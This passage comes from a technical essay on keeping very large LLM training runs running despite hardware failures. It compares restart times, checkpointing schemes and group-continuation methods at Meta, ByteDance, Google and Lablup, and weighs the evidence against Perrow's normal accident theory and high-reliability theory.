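Neither figure includes restarts. Epoch describes the 2.1 percent as time spent on "checkpointing and failure recovery", but its formula covers only saves and repeated work. Epoch separately estimates that loading a checkpoint on all of Llama 3's processors took about five minutes. Doing that every 3.1 hours adds 2.7 percent, for a total of nearly 5 percent. Meta reported an effective training time above 90 percent, which is consistent with this total but also with losing up to 18 minutes per unexpected interruption.

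Restarts matter more as runs grow. Epoch estimates that ordinary checkpoints would reach their limit at around 70 million GPUs, where a failure would occur every 2.5 seconds, as fast as the run could save. Even on a million GPUs, with a failure every three minutes, saves and repeated work would take about 17 percent of the time, and another failure would usually interrupt a five-minute restart.

Epoch suggests keeping copies of the checkpoint in the memory of other GPUs, so that a replacement machine can read its share from a neighbour. This would cut the time to save a checkpoint to about a third of a second and avoid loading everything from storage at once. Restarts may still be too slow, depending on what else happens during them.

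### Faster restarts, and runs that don't stop

ByteDance's system already works partly in this way. It saves a checkpoint at every step and stores backup copies on other machines, which slows training by less than 1 percent. It also keeps spare machines ready with the software installed. Wan and colleagues report an effective training time of up to 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Late in the run, that percentage fell somewhat when engineers added new code for training on long texts and the cluster began to fail more often.

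*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes similar success at Meta with about 32,000 GPUs, where full restarts still left 95 to 97 percent of the time for training. At 98,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes, even after much effort to shorten it. Setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds because the program had to compile code and prepare its data. The time for checkpoint loading and other start-up work hardly grew, so faster checkpoints alone would not have solved the problem.

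Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart takes ten minutes, only 44 percent of the time is left for training. This estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. At the interruption rate of their 32,000-GPU run, 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 50 minutes, and full restarts would leave 80 percent of the time for training. Both percentages would be lower if they included the time a run spends repeating work after it returns to a checkpoint.

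Their remedy is to let most of the run continue. They divide the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model:

1. When a GPU fails, its whole group drops out. The other groups notice because the exchange of gradients doesn't finish within 60 seconds.
2. Each remaining group checks whether all its members completed the exchange. If they did, the group updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
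3. The healthy groups go on training while the system replaces the faulty machine and restarts its group.
4. The restarted group copies the current weights from a healthy one. It contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress and receives the same total as everyone else, so all the groups finish that step with identical weights.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes the same approach at Meta with groups of about 4,000 GPUs.

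Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time to 80 percent, assuming each failure stops training for three minutes and slows it to eleven twelfths of full speed for seven. (Their printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80 percent.) In their one full-scale test, however, training stopped for three minutes when they shut down a group and for about 100 seconds more when it rejoined. At that rate, effective training time would be about 72 percent. They had since fixed two causes of delay but had not repeated the test, so the 80 percent is a projection.

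Google trained Gemini 2.5 with a related method that keeps the run going on fewer blocks of processors after a local failure. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, point out that the whole run still has to pause while the system detects the fault and rearranges the work. They call ordinary training "tightly coupled" and propose splitting it into several learners that never wait for each other. Each learner trains its own copy of the model, and a central program merges the copies piece by piece, using whichever learners have reported and leaving out any that have failed until they return.

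| Run or method | Processors | Effective training time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 55% | Estimated from its schedule |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | Above 90% | Reported |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Measured |
| Meta, full restarts | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Measured |
| Meta, full restarts | About 100,000 | 44% | Calculated |
| Meta, groups continue | About 100,000 | 80% | Calculated, after one test |
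| Google, elastic method | 1.2 million | 58% | Simulated |
| Google, eight separate learners | 1.2 million | 88% | Simulated |

The last two rows use a slightly different measure, which also counts missing processors as lost time. They assume that each processor fails once a year, about six times the rate in Llama 3's training. At Llama 3's rate, 1.2 million processors would have about as many failures as 200,000 do in the simulation. With 200,000 simulated processors, the elastic method scores 80 to 88 percent and eight learners score 96 to 98 percent. Separate learners would therefore still help, but by less than the table suggests.

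These methods give training some of the slack that Perrow's loosely coupled systems have, and they weaken the argument that a large run must be tightly coupled. But the GPUs within each group or learner are as tightly coupled as before, and a single bad GPU at Meta still halts 8,191 others.

Looser coupling can also interfere with learning. In one of Google's tests, on processors of different speeds, the central program merged results as soon as any learner was ready. No processor sat idle, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6, when every learner waited, to 25.7. A short waiting period raised it to 37.0. At Meta, the amount of data in each step changes whenever a group leaves or returns. In trials on 256 GPUs, this caused fluctuations but no lasting harm to the model.

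### Safeguards that cause trouble

Perrow distrusted added safety devices because each one can fail and gives failures another way to interact. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added the zirconium late in construction as a safety measure.

He also warned that backups often share a weakness with the thing they protect. Epoch's plan to keep several copies of each checkpoint in GPU memory relies on those copies failing independently. If a server fails once in 8,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a given ten-second step is about one in 3 million, and the chance that two particular servers both fail during that step is about one in 8 trillion. The second figure doesn't hold if both servers depend on the same power supply. Epoch recognizes this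 and would keep copies in remote storage to protect against power cuts and fires.

ByteDance relies on the same assumption when it decides how many spare machines to keep. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares for all but the worst 1 percent of cases, which meant four for a test job on 1,024 machines. But removing a whole suspect group, typically eight machines in the 9,600-GPU job, could use up a pool of four. This would only slow the restart, but the delay would come from two safeguards that each make sense separately.

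Another of ByteDance's practices could make faults harder to trace. To avoid extra stops, the system holds back minor code changes until the next failure, so a restart may bring in both a replacement machine and new code. Wan and colleagues know about this problem, so their system keeps the other machines unchanged and can undo the latest code.

Meta's full-scale test showed a clearer interaction between safeguards. The site had a system to smooth out sudden changes in power use, a sensible precaution given the swings engineers had seen with Llama 3. When Salpekar and colleagues shut down one group, all 98,000 GPUs paused. The pause triggered the power smoother, which delayed the recovery by 45 seconds. A separate bug reconfigured connections unnecessarily and added another 45 seconds. The engineers had expected a much shorter stop and worked out the reasons afterwards. The system protecting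 the power supply had interfered with the one protecting the run. This is the kind of side effect Perrow described, although the harm was slight and the engineers had caused the initial failure themselves.

The best evidence on automatic restarts comes from the B200 cluster, where Lablup's software waited about ten minutes after a failure and tried again. Over 73 days it made 12 chains of repeated attempts, and 4 of them (33.3 percent) got training running again. Of the 104 sessions that people started by hand, only 13 (12.5 percent) reached training.

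This comparison overstates how well the software works, because a chain contains many attempts. The 12 chains included 61 retries. If each successful chain ended with one successful retry, 4 of the 61 retries worked, or about 7 percent. One chain failed 30 times in a row, and without it the rate would be 4 of 31, about the same as for manual starts. The likely advantage of automatic retries is that they happen at night and on weekends. Median downtime was 1.9 hours after automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours after manual ones, though the first figure is based on only four cases.

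Most of the failed chains of restarts had software or network problems that a restart could not fix. Restarting restores the model but also the conditions that led to the failure, so a permanent fault comes back. According to Lablup, these failed retries took up 2.7 percent of total training time, or about 35 hours of cluster time.

Some retries failed because there weren't enough machines. The job needed 60 servers, and the scheduler wouldn't start it with fewer. The cluster had only three spares, and operators often kept suspect servers out of the main job by giving them small jobs. In one episode, technicians replaced faulty hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the pool while the software kept retrying for hours.

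This episode resembles the closed valves at Three Mile Island, where maintenance had also left a backup unavailable when it was needed. At least two things failed, the hardware and the licence. Together they kept the run from restarting, though neither would have done so with more spares. If lost time counts as damage to the run, this is a plausible system accident, though a minor one. It is unclear how long the run's operators took to understand the problem, but they later switched to licences that could move between machines.

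Restarts also put a heavy load on storage. Loading took 33 minutes on average on a cluster with about a thirtieth as many GPUs as Llama 3's, far longer than the five minutes Epoch estimated for Llama 3. Reads used only 21.5 percent of the storage network's maximum bandwidth on average, but each read request spent more than half its time waiting in a queue. Lablup concludes that a faster network would probably not help much.

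### Checkpoints that contain the fault

Rolling back works only if engineers notice the fault while they still have a checkpoint from before it. Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to notice in time. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped in value by more than 10 million.

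Extra copies of the model offer little protection against corruption, because they all receive the same corrupted average. A restarted group at Meta would copy the damaged weights from groups that are still running. ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every step, which works well for replacing a broken machine, but the newest checkpoint is also the most likely to include recent corruption.

Older checkpoints in permanent storage are therefore essential, but keeping them takes a lot of space. Meta's system saves a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If engineers discovered a fault two days late and wanted every checkpoint from that period, they would need about 87. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 24 terabytes, so together they would fill about 2,100 terabytes, nearly the whole capacity of the B200 cluster's storage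 system. A team can instead keep one checkpoint a day, but it may then have to repeat up to an extra day of training.

Even with a good checkpoint, the run would lose two days of work on thousands of GPUs. Checkpoints give a run slack against a hidden fault only if at least one was saved before the fault began.

### High-reliability organizations

The dispute over whether safeguards can keep up with such failures is much older than large language models. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. They observed air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, helped develop their findings into high-reliability theory.

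These researchers found that the organizations put safety ahead of output and looked for small errors before they grew. On a carrier, several people watch the same landing, and even a junior sailor can call it off. Officers give the orders during routine work, but when things speed up, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Weick stressed that people there can't learn by trial and error, because the first error may be fatal. They rely on drills, simulations and stories about past close calls.

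In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Perrow's normal accident theory. High-reliability theorists expect backups to make a system safer, while Perrow expects them to add complexity and hide faults. High-reliability theorists also think organizations can learn from their mistakes, but Sagan, developing Perrow's side, argues that people who fear blame will conceal errors and that leaders have goals besides safety.

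Sagan chose to study the control of American nuclear weapons, where the high-reliability view should have done well because the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. He found many more close calls than he would have expected if that view were right. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could tell a real attack from a broken communication line. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If the bomber had hit the station, this backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow's theory better, though defenders of the high-reliability view could fairly point out that there had been no accidental nuclear war.

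The progress since OPT-175B seems to support high-reliability theory. Meta raised effective training time from about 55 percent on 992 GPUs to at least 95 percent on about 32,000. Its engineers also rehearse failures, much as an aircraft carrier's crew does. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test their diagnostic tool, which identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. They also used ordinary processors to simulate a run on 100,000 GPUs and found that checking which groups were healthy would take nine seconds. They had cut this to 0.7 seconds by the time the real cluster was ready.

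Most of the known improvements came from engineering. BF16 removed a common source of instability, health checks removed bad servers, and software took over restarts that engineers had done by hand. This fits the view of Dulac, Marais and Leveson, who want to design hazards out, better than it fits a theory about the habits of skilled crews. It is also compatible with Perrow's recommendation to loosen the coupling of risky systems.

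Effective training time is a poor test of Perrow's theory because it reflects the time lost to all failures, most of them routine, while his theory concerns a rare kind. A run could reach 97 percent effective training time and still lose part of the other 3 percent to a normal accident. It could also finish on schedule with undetected damage to its weights, which illustrates the difference between reliability and safety that Dulac and colleagues emphasize.

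Training teams can also tolerate more failures than carrier crews, because a failed restart costs money but kills nobody. Their engineers can therefore learn by trial and error, and they change the system while it is running. ByteDance's engineers repeatedly replaced the code during one model's training, which made it train 1.58 times as fast as at the start, and they accepted the additional failures. That is a reasonable trade for a training team, though it would be alarming in an air traffic control centre.

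Engineers can learn by trial and error only if they see the errors, though, and silent corruption can hide them. In this respect, training teams are closer to Weick's organizations and have the same reason to search for trouble before anything appears wrong. Meta now runs the same training steps repeatedly on individual servers and compares the results, which can reveal faults that don't appear in the logs.
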